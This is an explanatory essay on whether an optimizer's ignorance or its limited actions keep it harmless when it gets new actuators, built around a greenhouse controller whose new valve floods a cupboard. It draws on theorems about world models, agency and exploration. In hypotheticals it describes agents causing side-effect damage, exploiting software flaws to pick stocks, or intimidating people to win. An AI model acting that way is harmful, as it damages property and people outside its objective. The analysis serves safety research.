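# Whether a narrow world model limits what an optimizer can do with new actuators

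## What it means to give an optimizer a new actuator

An optimizer is a system that selects actions, plans or policies by how well they score on an objective. An actuator is any channel through which such a system affects the world, such as a motor, a valve, a software tool or a message to a person. People often add actuators to working systems, as when a factory fits a new gripper to a robot arm or a company gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text) access to the office email.

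Before an optimizer gets a new actuator, either of two limits can keep it harmless. An action limit means it has no channel through which to do damage. A knowledge limit means it has such a channel, but nothing in it predicts what the channel could do. Adding an actuator deliberately loosens the action limit. People disagree about whether the knowledge limit then holds.

For example, a greenhouse controller might read a thermometer once a minute and pick one of four heater levels (off, low, medium or high). Its designers reward it for holding the room at 20 °C. An engineer then wires a fifth output to a water valve. Water cools the room, which no heater level can do on a hot afternoon, so the valve helps the controller meet its objective. Leaving the valve open also floods an electrical cupboard. The controller has no sensor there, and its reward depends only on temperature. The flood is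 therefore a side effect, meaning a consequence of an action that the objective neither rewards nor penalises.

### The parts of a controller

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the textbook form, a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g). The policy assigns a probability to each possible action a_t, given the history h_t of observations and actions and the task g. In the greenhouse, h_t is the past temperatures and heater settings, and g is "hold 20 °C". A system's action space is the set of actions it can choose from, and the greenhouse controller's contains four actions.

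For most of his paper, Zhu assumes that this set stays the same. He adds in a remark that real agents have different motors, interfaces and tools, and that an extra variable b, for the body, could represent these differences. The action space, the dynamics and the policy would then all depend on b. An engineer who installs a valve changes b, and this causes problems if the policy does not change with it.

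A world model is whatever in a system predicts what follows from an action in a given state: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the state at time t. Some systems store f explicitly. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that experiments on business records and writes f as a list of rules, each pairing a condition with the change that follows from it. If editing the quantity on a line also changes the line's total, the agent infers a rule linking the two. A similar list for a greenhouse might have four entries, such as "high for one minute: plus 0.4 °C", and none about water.

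Other systems hold a world model only implicitly, in the pattern of their choices. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret (its shortfall against the best available policy) stays within a bound across a large set of changes to that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result and gives an algorithm for recovering the model from the agent's policy. Both theorems apply only to agents with broad competence, so neither implies that a controller that has only ever picked heater levels in one building contains a model of plumbing.

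A planner is an optimizer that chooses actions by searching over the outcomes its world model predicts. One common version, model predictive control, works out the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first, and then repeats the calculation with the new reading. For a ten-minute horizon, the four heater levels give 4^10, or about one million, sequences, and a fifth action raises that to nearly ten million. The planner searches these sequences in its model, without trying them in the greenhouse. A model-free learner instead adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it receives.

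Systems also differ in whether they keep learning. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning in deployed systems, treats learning as a search over a set of policies. A system with a frozen policy has ended the search and settled on one policy for all future use, while a continual learner never stops searching. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) sets out this idea formally. The difference can depend on a single setting, the step size, which determines how far each new experience moves the policy's parameters. The system keeps learning unless the step size shrinks to zero.

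However, a system's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares fourteen ways for a language model to adapt while in use. Some replay earlier attempts in the text the model reads, some update its weights, and some do both. The business-records agent never updates its language model and stores everything it learns in the rule list. A claim that a system is frozen therefore has to cover its notes and input as well as its weights.

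### Three ways to connect the valve

Suppose the greenhouse policy is a neural network with four output units, one for each heater level. The engineer's fifth wire is then connected to no unit, so the network cannot control the valve, however good its predictions, and the valve stays in whatever position it takes without a signal. For the network to control the valve, somebody has to add a fifth unit, whose weights are untrained. If those weights are random, the valve opens according to an arbitrary function of the temperature readings. If the engineer sets them so that the unit is never selected, the valve stays shut until somebody resumes training.

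Suppose the engineer runs short of terminals and moves the wire for "high" from the heater to the valve. The rewiring changes nothing inside the network, which still chooses among four labels. On a cold night it picks "high", the valve opens, the room gets colder, and the network picks "high" again. The cupboard floods and the score on the objective falls, without the network needing to predict anything about water.

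A third kind of policy takes its action space as part of its input. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), on AI agents for research in cosmology, writes such a policy as a_t ~ π(· | G, T, C_{t−1}), where G is the goal, T the available tools and C_{t−1} the context before the decision. If the greenhouse ran on such a language model, the engineer could add the valve without changing any parameters, by typing one line into the tool list: "open_valve: releases water from the roof sprinklers". Unlike in the other two cases, this line gives the policy both a new channel and a description of what it does.

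Whether rewiring changes the agent or its surroundings depends on where one draws the line between them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or part of the world. If the line is at the network's output units, rewiring changes the environment but not the action space. If it is at the pipes, the action space loses a heater level and gains a valve. For questions of harm, the pipes are the better place to draw the line, because that is where the system acts on the cupboard.

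### Testing which limit does the work

A counterfactual test distinguishes the limit set by an optimizer's knowledge from the limit set by its available actions. The test first adds knowledge while holding the actions fixed, then returns to the original optimizer and adds actions while holding the knowledge fixed. Comparing the results shows which change produces harm.

The greenhouse test assumes that the controller is a planner that has a table of predicted temperature changes and skips any action missing from the table. Planners differ in how they treat missing entries, and the results depend on this. The added knowledge is an entry for water that predicts cooling. The weather is hot except in the rewired case, which takes place on a cold night.

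| Starting point | Add knowledge, same actions | Add the valve, same knowledge | What kept the cupboard dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater only, no entry for water | Dry | Dry | Either limit, alone |
| Heater only, entry for water already present | Nothing to add | Flood | Action limit |
| Valve connected, no entry for water | Flood | Nothing to add | Knowledge limit |
| Heater only, no entry for water, engineer reuses the "high" wire | Dry | Flood | Action limit |

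Adding the knowledge or the valve alone leaves the cupboard dry, but adding both floods it. A tester who tried only the separate changes might misread the top row and conclude that the system is safe to extend, so the test needs a third run with both changes.

The top and bottom rows start with the same controller but end differently because the engineer connects the valve differently. In the bottom row, the planner's table still predicts that "high" warms the room, so the planner acts on a prediction that is no longer true. The lack of an entry for water protects against a new output but not against a rewired one. Whether a system's ignorance makes it harmless therefore depends on both the system and how it is extended.

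It also matters which knowledge the tester adds. If the tester adds that water cools the room, the planner has a reason to open the valve. If the tester also adds that an open valve floods the cupboard, the plan doesn't change, because the reward doesn't include the cupboard. But if the cupboard supplied the heater, a flood would leave the room colder on the next cold night, and a planner that looked far enough ahead would have a reason to close the valve.

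With a listed action, the tester has to separate the channel from the knowledge of what it does. The tester can do this by listing the action under a bare name such as "output_5", recording what the model does, and then adding the description.

### Whether the deployed controller is an agent

The greenhouse network with the rewired valve does damage without aiming at anything to do with water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to make that intuition exact. It proposes that an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers responded differently.

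Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap. The evidence of agency is that the mouse starts going left when it learns of the change.

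The same kind of experiment shows that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. It stops adapting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. A greenhouse controller that has learned to use the valve would change its policy if water cooled the room more or less strongly, but not if someone installed a drain under the cupboard. By this test, the controller is directed at the temperature and floods the cupboard incidentally.

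The effect of a new actuator depends on when the change happens. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system fixes its policy, to which it can adapt, from those made afterwards, to which it cannot. In their example, which resembles the rewired greenhouse, somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat carries on as before, so by their account it is not an agent. Had its designers known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its policy to earn more reward, as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

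The greenhouse controller alone is therefore a different system from the controller plus its training pipeline. The frozen network will not learn that "high" now means water, but the combined system will adapt if the training process is reconnected. This can happen without anyone deciding to train the controller on the valve. *Position* describes the usual practice as fixing a policy and letting it degrade until the decline triggers retraining. Rewiring the heater causes such a decline, so the change that the frozen policy could not handle may itself restart learning after deployment. An assessment of the greenhouse should cover what restarts training and whether the valve will be connected when it does.

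Failing the test for agency also doesn't make a system safe. The thermostat with the altered heater keeps cooling a cold room, and the frozen network floods the cupboard. But a frozen system cannot find the best use for the new channel. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, distinguishes a system's degrees of freedom (the options it can choose between) from its influence and its adaptation. The valve increases the system's options and influence but not its adaptation.

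In the comments on *Discovering agents*, the forum post that announced the paper, Roman Leventov objected to counting a system together with its creation process, because most people take agents to be physical systems and would find the combined object counterintuitive. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author of the paper replied that the reflex would be different had humans evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably does not quite qualify. Leventov's objection is partly about words, but the distinction still matters for the cupboard, because the thing that adapts may be in the greenhouse or back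 at the manufacturer.

Abel and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that nothing in a system settles whether it is adaptive, so the observer has to choose. A policy that turns each reading into a heater level is adaptive if any change of output counts, but fixed if the test is whether the same reading always produces the same level. Kenton and colleagues concede a related point, that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. This is less of a problem for an engineer with a valve, because the engineer's question already determines which description to use. The engineer is asking about a change in what an output does, and can compare the responses to the same temperatures before and after that change.

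The division between an adapting trainer and a frozen policy fits language models least well. MacDermott and colleagues observe that these models can learn some things from the prompt, the text they receive while in use. A greenhouse model with frozen weights could read a note saying that "high" now opens a valve, and then choose differently. By the adaptation criterion, the deployed system itself would have some degree of agency. How much it has would depend on whether the prompt describes what the valve does, and on how well the model uses that information.

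## The view that an optimizer cannot use what it does not model

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, never spells out a death threat with its stones. Such a threat might win games by frightening opponents into resigning, and AlphaGo could make one without any new actuator, just by placing stones. It would not try this even with more computing power or training on a board large enough to write on. One explanation is that its model of the game does not include human psychology, in which case its limited knowledge keeps it harmless.

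AlphaGo chooses moves by simulating possible continuations and estimating the chance of winning from each resulting position under the rules of Go. The simulated opponent replies with strong Go moves and cannot read, so AlphaGo rates a row of stones shaped like letters as a row of weak moves.

The same reasoning applies to a system that picks stocks for its owner and can send requests to Wikipedia. In principle, a request could exploit an undiscovered flaw in the site's software. But if the system has learned in training only that requests return articles, its model of the web contains no such flaws, and it never identifies an attack as a way to pick better stocks. This view implies that the system would stay harmless even if its owner asked for a working attack, because it would find no flaws in its model. That conclusion depends heavily on the training data, since the public web contains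 many descriptions of software flaws.

Others think AlphaGo never tried to intimidate its opponents because of its training data and search method. It learned from games between strong players and from playing against itself, and these could teach it very little about human fear. If it had trained against accurate simulations of people, it would probably have learned to intimidate them, especially if the simulated people never adapted. Its search also favours lines of play that already look promising, and a threat half spelled out in stones only wastes moves. One could test this explanation by adding a rule that spelling "I WIN" in stones wins at once, and seeing which training methods lead a program to discover it. These points explain how the gap in AlphaGo's model arose, but they also mean that different training could fill it.

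*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* offers a rival explanation, using the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. The paper relies on a standard philosophical account in which an agent acts on beliefs, which represent the world, and desires, which dispose it to change the world. AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, but it has no desire to win matches. If it had that desire and adequate beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. On this account, learning psychology would not make AlphaZero dangerous.

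The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if somebody gave AlphaGo an accurate model of human fear. If its objective counts a resignation as a win, threats become useful, so only ignorance was preventing them. Threats remain useless if the objective counts only positions on the board. A narrow objective would not stop the greenhouse controller from opening the valve, because doing so serves that objective. The paper also describes Iron Ore AI, a hypothetical system with a broad goal (producing pig iron) but few beliefs. Ignorance is the only protection against such a system, which looks harmless until it learns that there is ore under people's houses. According to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone would build one by mistake.

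### Planning inside a model

In the formal version of the argument, a planner in state s picks the action a that maximises V(s, a; M), the value its world model M predicts for taking a. The real effects of a do not appear in this expression, so they can affect the choice only through M. If M predicts that a new actuator does nothing, the planner never ranks using it above doing nothing, however useful or destructive the actuator really is.

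Suppose the greenhouse planner's table predicts that the four heater levels warm the room by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 °C a minute. Suppose also that opening the valve actually cools the room by 0.5 °C a minute. The planner picks the action with the smallest expected distance from 20 °C one minute ahead, so its behaviour depends on what the table contains for the valve.

| Entry for the valve | Hot afternoon, room at 26 °C | Cold night, room at 15 °C |
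|---|---|---|
| None, and the planner skips missing entries | Shut | Shut |
| No change | Tie with "off" | Shut |
| +0.6 °C, extrapolated from the heater levels | Shut | Open |
| Any temperature from 10 to 30 °C, all equally likely | Open | Shut |
| −0.5 °C, the true effect | Open | Shut |

The argument fully holds only in the top row. When the table predicts no change, the planner has no reason to prefer or avoid the valve on a hot afternoon. If its code takes the first of several equally good actions, and "off" comes first, the valve stays shut. If it breaks ties at random, the valve opens half the time. With a ten-minute horizon, 1,024 sequences of "off" and "valve" tie for the best score, and only one of them never opens the valve. A small penalty for using any output other than "off" would break the tie in favor of "off", but a programmer who wasn't thinking about floods might not include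 one.

The extrapolated entry could come from a model that takes the output's number as its input. Because outputs 1 to 4 warmed the room by increasing amounts, the model predicts that output 5, the valve, will warm it even more. On a cold night it predicts 15.6 °C for the valve and 15.4 °C for "high", so the planner opens the valve. The room cools to 14.5 °C, and unless something corrects the model, the planner repeats the mistake, as the network with the rewired heater did. This is consistent with the formal argument, because the planner chose according to its model. The argument rules out opening the valve in order to cool the room, but the planner can still open it in a mistaken attempt to heat the room.

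An entry that represents ignorance by treating all outcomes as equally likely leads the planner to use the valve when the temperature is far from its target. A uniform guess between 10 and 30 °C has an expected distance of 5 °C from the 20 °C target, which is worse than staying at 23 °C but better than staying at 26 °C. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built planners with this kind of default in *World Models in Pieces*. They trained each planner on a limited number of random steps and assigned equal probabilities to the outcomes of any action it had never tried in a given state. In a maze with 625 positions, the planner took near-optimal routes to a key and a door that lay on steps it modelled accurately. When a pen and paper lay on steps it modelled badly, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

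Designers sometimes leave actions out of a planner's search on purpose. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026), a language model lists the actions that make sense in the current state, and the planner considers only those. If exactly one sequence of L actions solves a task, a random search over n actions needs n^L attempts on average. For a three-step task, that is a million attempts with 100 actions but 125 with a shortlist of five. In a task that required moving three simulated blocks close together, a planner that used the shortlist found rewarding states, while one that considered every action found none within its budget.

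If every solution needs an action that is missing from the shortlist, the expected number of attempts is infinite. Khetarpal and colleagues also ran a search with a perfect simulator as its world model and varied only the accuracy of the list of available actions. Errors in the list alone made planning fail badly. This supports the view, because even perfect predictions are useless for an action that the planner never considers.

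However, the same paper proposes loosening the limit by spending a small share of the search on actions outside the shortlist, and proves that an adaptive version of this performs within a modest factor of the best fixed share for each task. In the greenhouse, this would bring the valve back into the search, and whether it opens would then depend on its entry in the table. The argument covers only search inside a model, not systems that search by trying actions on the real valve.

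### The theorem about general agents

Many optimizers have no table that an engineer can inspect. *General agents contain world models* gives a reason to think that a network trained only on rewards would still need to contain predictions of what the valve does in order to master it, at least if the network can achieve many different goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ stays the same over time. Goals are instructions such as "reach this state eventually" or "reach it on the next step". A goal can chain several of these in order or offer alternatives, and its depth n is the length of its longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every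 goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

For any such agent that chooses deterministically and sees the full state, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds at deeper goals. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound falls from about 0.105 at depth 51 to about 0.033 at depth 501. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on deep enough goals.

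The proof uses an agent's bets to estimate a probability P, such as the probability that opening the valve at 26 °C brings the room down to 25 °C within a minute. The agent must return to 26 °C and open the valve some number of times, say 20. Its first action commits it to a bet that the room will reach 25 °C either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches at a value of k close to 20 × P, so its choices reveal P without anyone looking inside it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, illustrates this with 20 attempts, a true probability of 0.35 and a failure rate of 0.2. The switch comes at 6, which gives an estimate of 0.30, but it could equally have come at 5 or 7.

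The original paper also tested the method on agents that break its assumptions, trained on randomly chosen steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the bound guaranteed nothing. But the recovered model's average error was low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

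In a related theorem, Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent competent only with a particular subset of actions must encode a model of those actions. The theorem does not require the agent to model other actions, so a controller that has mastered the four heater levels need not contain any information about water.

### What the theorem implies about an unmodelled valve

By the contrapositive of the theorem, an agent cannot be reliably skilled, in the theorem's sense, with an actuator whose effects its policy does not encode. Suppose opening the valve at 26 °C brings the room to 25 °C with probability 0.9, but the agent's bets imply a probability of 0.5. The error is 0.4, but the theorem allows at most 0.063 for this transition if the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth up to 51. The agent must therefore achieve at least one of those goals less than 90% as often as the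 best agent would.

The theorem does not imply that the agent will leave the valve alone, that it will fail at every goal involving the valve, or that its failures will be harmless. An agent that opens the valve at random can flood the cupboard without any model. An agent that has learned to cool the room with the valve needs to predict temperatures, but it need not predict floods unless they affect its goals.

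A tester also cannot conclude from poor performance that an agent lacks a good model. As the original paper points out, an agent may have learned how its environment works and still plan badly. Lu and colleagues draw no conclusions about steps on which their agents perform poorly, because they cannot tell whether the planning or the model is at fault. An agent that handles the valve clumsily in a test may still have a good model of the valve, which a better planning procedure could use.

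Three features of the theorem also limit what it can show about harm.

The theorem does not guarantee that an agent models rare transitions, and many accidents are rare transitions. Suppose opening the valve floods the cupboard once in a thousand times. At depth 501 and a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.0021 in the agent's estimate of this 0.001 probability. The agent could therefore treat the flood as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions, so it can be very good at using the valve while having no information about the floods.

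The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. The paper proves that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve at once, its policy reveals nothing about any individual transition probability. Such an agent needs to rank its actions but not to know how likely each outcome is. It could know that the valve is more likely than "off" to cool the room, while either probability, taken alone, could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. A greenhouse controller that looks only one minute ahead might therefore use the valve well without encoding a full model of it, and may be able to start a flood within that minute.

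The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other state, because its bets require the agent to return to the same state again and again to repeat the action. Irreversible harm breaks this assumption. If water ruins the electrical cupboard for good, the agent can never return to the state before the flood. The theorem would cover the greenhouse only if somebody could always dry out and repair the cupboard. So it does not show that an agent must learn about irreversible effects to be competent elsewhere.

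### Competence in some places and not others

Lu and colleagues question whether any realistic agent meets the original theorem's conditions for every goal. They prove that if a deterministic policy without memory is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it does worse than that rate allows. Their alternative is to test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, the error for that transition is at most

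(1 / (2(n + 1))) × 1/(1 − 2δ) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.043 at depth 51, less than half the original bound. At depth 501 it gives about 0.032, roughly the same as the original. The second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so the original bound is tighter for very deep goals.

A test of single transitions suits the valve better, since the engineer wants to know about that one valve. But the test requires a reliable outside estimate of the true probability to check the agent against. An engineer who does not know how the valve behaves would first have to measure it or build a simulator. The paper also proves that, for goals on which an agent performs badly, there is always a false model of the world that makes its behaviour look competent, so watching the agent use the valve would not be enough to show what it predicts.

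The original paper describes a variant that may be more useful here. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, correct or not, the same betting procedure recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. Applied to the greenhouse planner with the extrapolated entry, the procedure would reveal the mistaken prediction that the valve heats the room. An engineer could find this out before connecting any water, provided that the controller accepts goals of the required form and plans consistently with its model.

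### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The greenhouse controller has no sensor in the cupboard, so it never observes the full state of its surroundings. The original theorem does not cover this case because it assumes full observation, and its proof also assumes that the agent never randomises its choices. Cifuentes removed both assumptions in February 2026.

For randomised agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two sides of every bet would achieve half the best success rate while revealing nothing. The error bound is also looser for these agents. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501. Randomness lets an agent have less precise knowledge, but the agent must still have some.

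The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks identical to it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state and try the action as many times as necessary. Being unable to see the state therefore does not lower the best possible success rate. The only choice that requires knowledge is the initial bet, for which the agent must know P but not which state it is in.

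Cifuentes points out that this depends on how the goals are phrased. His goals refer to the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without observing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always received the same observation could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. He also warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

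For the greenhouse, the distinction determines whether the controller has to model the flood. If it had goals about the state of the cupboard and achieved them as reliably as the theorem requires, its policy would have to encode how the valve affects the cupboard, even without a sensor there. But its actual objective refers only to thermometer readings, so the theorem does not require its policy to encode anything about the cupboard.

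*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines goals about observations directly. The agent bets on what its sensors will show after a given sequence of actions, such as whether the thermometer will read below 25 °C after three minutes with the valve open. A single bet shows only whether the agent puts the chance above or below one half. To recover the probability, the tester asks the agent to choose between betting on the event and a lottery with known odds, then repeats this with different odds. If the agent makes no mistakes, ten lotteries with evenly spaced odds give a typical error of at most 0.05.

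Nayebi's results require good performance only on average across the tests, and he notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, a controller may have the task of predicting thermometer readings over several hours. If the cupboard supplies the heater, the controller might have to track whether the cupboard has flooded, because a flood would change later readings. If the cupboard supplies only the lights in another building, a flood would not affect the readings, and the controller can be fully competent at its task without representing the flood.

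## The view that a learner will find out what its actuators do

On this view, ignorance of an actuator cannot keep a learner harmless for long, because it lasts only until the system has tried the actuator a few times. A greenhouse controller that sometimes acts at random will open a new water valve within hours, because it can try an output without predicting the effect. A planner that skips every action missing from its table could run the same greenhouse for years without opening the valve.

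Suppose the engineer replaces the planner with a model-free learner and connects five outputs (the four heater levels and the valve). The learner scores each output by how much closer to 20 °C it has brought the room on average, with separate scores for when the room is above 20 °C and when it is below. Each minute, the learner picks the best-scoring output with probability 0.95 and one of the five at random with probability 0.05, a rule called ε-greedy exploration. An output it has never tried gets the lowest possible score, so only a random pick can open the valve for the first time.

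A random pick selects the valve one time in five, so the chance that the controller opens it in any minute is 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01. The chance that it has opened the valve at least once is 63% after 100 minutes and 95% after five hours. From an opening on a cold night, the controller learns only that the valve makes a cold room colder. If the room is too hot for four hours a day, the chance of at least one opening during those hours is 91% by the end of the first day and 99% by the end of the second.

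After one such opening on a hot afternoon, the controller opens the valve in 96% of hot minutes. "Off" brings the room no closer to 20 °C and the heater levels take it further away, but the valve brings it 0.5 °C closer, so the valve gets the top score. The controller began with no prediction about water, and it now stores only two numbers for the valve, one for hot rooms and one for cold.

In this example, the random openings alone do little damage. They would keep the valve open for three minutes in a row only about once in two years, so if the cupboard floods after ten minutes of running water, they would almost never flood it. But a controller that has learned to use the valve needs about twelve minutes of water to bring the room from 26 °C to 20 °C, and it is likely to flood the cupboard on the first full afternoon it does so.

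How long the controller takes to first open the valve depends on design choices unrelated to water. With 100 outputs instead of five, the average wait for a random opening grows to 2,000 minutes, or about a day and a half. If the designers gave untried outputs a high starting score, a technique called optimism, the controller would try the five outputs in turn and reach the valve within about five minutes.

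### Learning in any environment

The greenhouse is an easy place to learn because the valve does the same thing every hot afternoon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that must learn without such regularity. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In some of these, the effects of an action change over time, depend on the distant past or cannot be undone. At each step the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected average reward from the current step on, with earlier rewards weighted more heavily.

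An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of this class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. For example, suppose one button gives a reward two times in three and a second button gives the same reward one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pressing the better button must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep pressing the worse button forever, as long as it does so more and more rarely, such as only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

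Lattimore and Hutter introduced both definitions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Both compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. As they point out, an agent that walks into a "hell" it cannot leave therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. If the controller caused a flood that permanently cut the greenhouse's power, it would still meet both standards.

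Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal provided it does not become more and more far-sighted over time. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. Randomness helps because an agent can keep exploring forever while its chance of exploring at each step falls towards zero. For example, if the chance at step t is 1/t, the expected number of explorations grows without limit.

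An exploration rate that falls as 1/t is not enough by itself to ensure that a learner finds out what its actuators do. Suppose a valve cools the room only at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling each time. If a controller with five outputs explores at random with probability 1/t, its exploration would open the valve during those minutes only 0.4 times on average over its entire life (one fifth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). Inq avoids this because its exploration depends on how much it has left to learn.

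Another solution is never to lower the rate of random actions. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) analyse an agent that, like the greenhouse controller, takes the best-scoring action most of the time and a random one at a fixed rate. The agent predicts only its own future rewards, without simulating its environment or planning ahead. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually comes within any chosen distance ε of the best possible, if its initial hypotheses include the true pattern of its own rewards.

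The proof requires an exploration rate far below 5%. To come within 0.1 of the best value when each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, it sets the rate at no more than 0.001. At that rate the controller would open the valve by chance about once in three and a half days. Kim and Lee conclude that this kind of optimality does not require an explicit world model. Their conclusion is compatible with *General agents contain world models*, which concerns what a competent policy encodes implicitly.

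### The Try Everything Lemma

Cohen and colleagues' main result needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may receive the top reward repeatedly, but not almost all the time. In a greenhouse where a reward of 1 means exactly 20 °C, for example, sun and draughts might keep the value from rising above 0.8. Without this assumption, an agent that already received nearly perfect rewards would have almost nothing to gain from exploring and could stop.

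Given that assumption, they prove that an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. More exactly, take any behaviour that a program could specify, any number of steps m, and any situation that a program could recognise and that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent carries out the behaviour for m steps from that situation infinitely many times. The same holds for a weakly optimal agent if the situation also keeps taking up some fixed share of all steps.

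The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent opens the valve on seven hot afternoons and then never again in the heat, although hot afternoons keep coming. Imagine a second greenhouse that matches the real one until the eighth such opening, after which every reward is 1 forever. If a program can simulate the real greenhouse, adding a counter lets it simulate the second, so the second greenhouse belongs to the class in which the agent must do well.

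An agent that never makes the eighth opening gets the same readings and rewards in both greenhouses, so it behaves the same way in both. But in the second greenhouse, opening the valve on any hot afternoon has a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays near 0.8. This gap of about 0.2 recurs every hot afternoon, so the agent never becomes optimal there, although the definition requires it to become optimal in every environment of the class. The agent therefore cannot stop at seven openings or, by the same argument, at any other number.

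The proof extends to longer behaviours by induction. It first shows that the agent keeps making one-minute openings forever. The next step uses a greenhouse that gives a reward after one more two-minute opening. Every one-minute opening then leaves the agent one step from the reward, and it must eventually take that step.

This argument works even if the agent gives the second greenhouse a probability of one in a billion, because asymptotic optimality requires it to do well in every environment in the class, regardless of how likely each one is.

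### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. By the lemma, a strongly optimal agent follows that course infinitely many times. If each attempt floods the cupboard with probability 0.01, the chance that the cupboard is still dry is 37% after 100 attempts, less than 1% after 500, and approaches zero as the attempts continue.

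Cohen and colleagues prove from this that any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point no recognisable opportunity for it keeps coming back. For weakly optimal agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The theorem therefore implies that an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot reach any fatal state has lost much of its ability to act.

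Before the engineer installs the valve, no sequence of heater levels can flood the cupboard, so the flood is inaccessible and need never happen. Connecting the valve makes it accessible on every hot afternoon. The theorem implies that a strongly optimal controller will then flood the cupboard eventually, unless something removes the opportunity, such as somebody shutting off the water or moving the cupboard. This is true even though the controller started without a model of water and its reward ignores floods, so of the two limits, only an action limit can prevent the flood.

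The theorem does not strictly cover this flood, because Cohen and colleagues define an event as a set of possible histories of actions, observations and rewards. The greenhouse controller has no sensor in the cupboard, so a flood that never affects its readings is not an event in this sense. But the lemma concerns the agent's actions, whatever it can observe. The controller will hold the valve open for half an hour infinitely many times, and if each opening has some fixed chance of flooding the cupboard, the cupboard will eventually flood, whether or not a sensor detects it.

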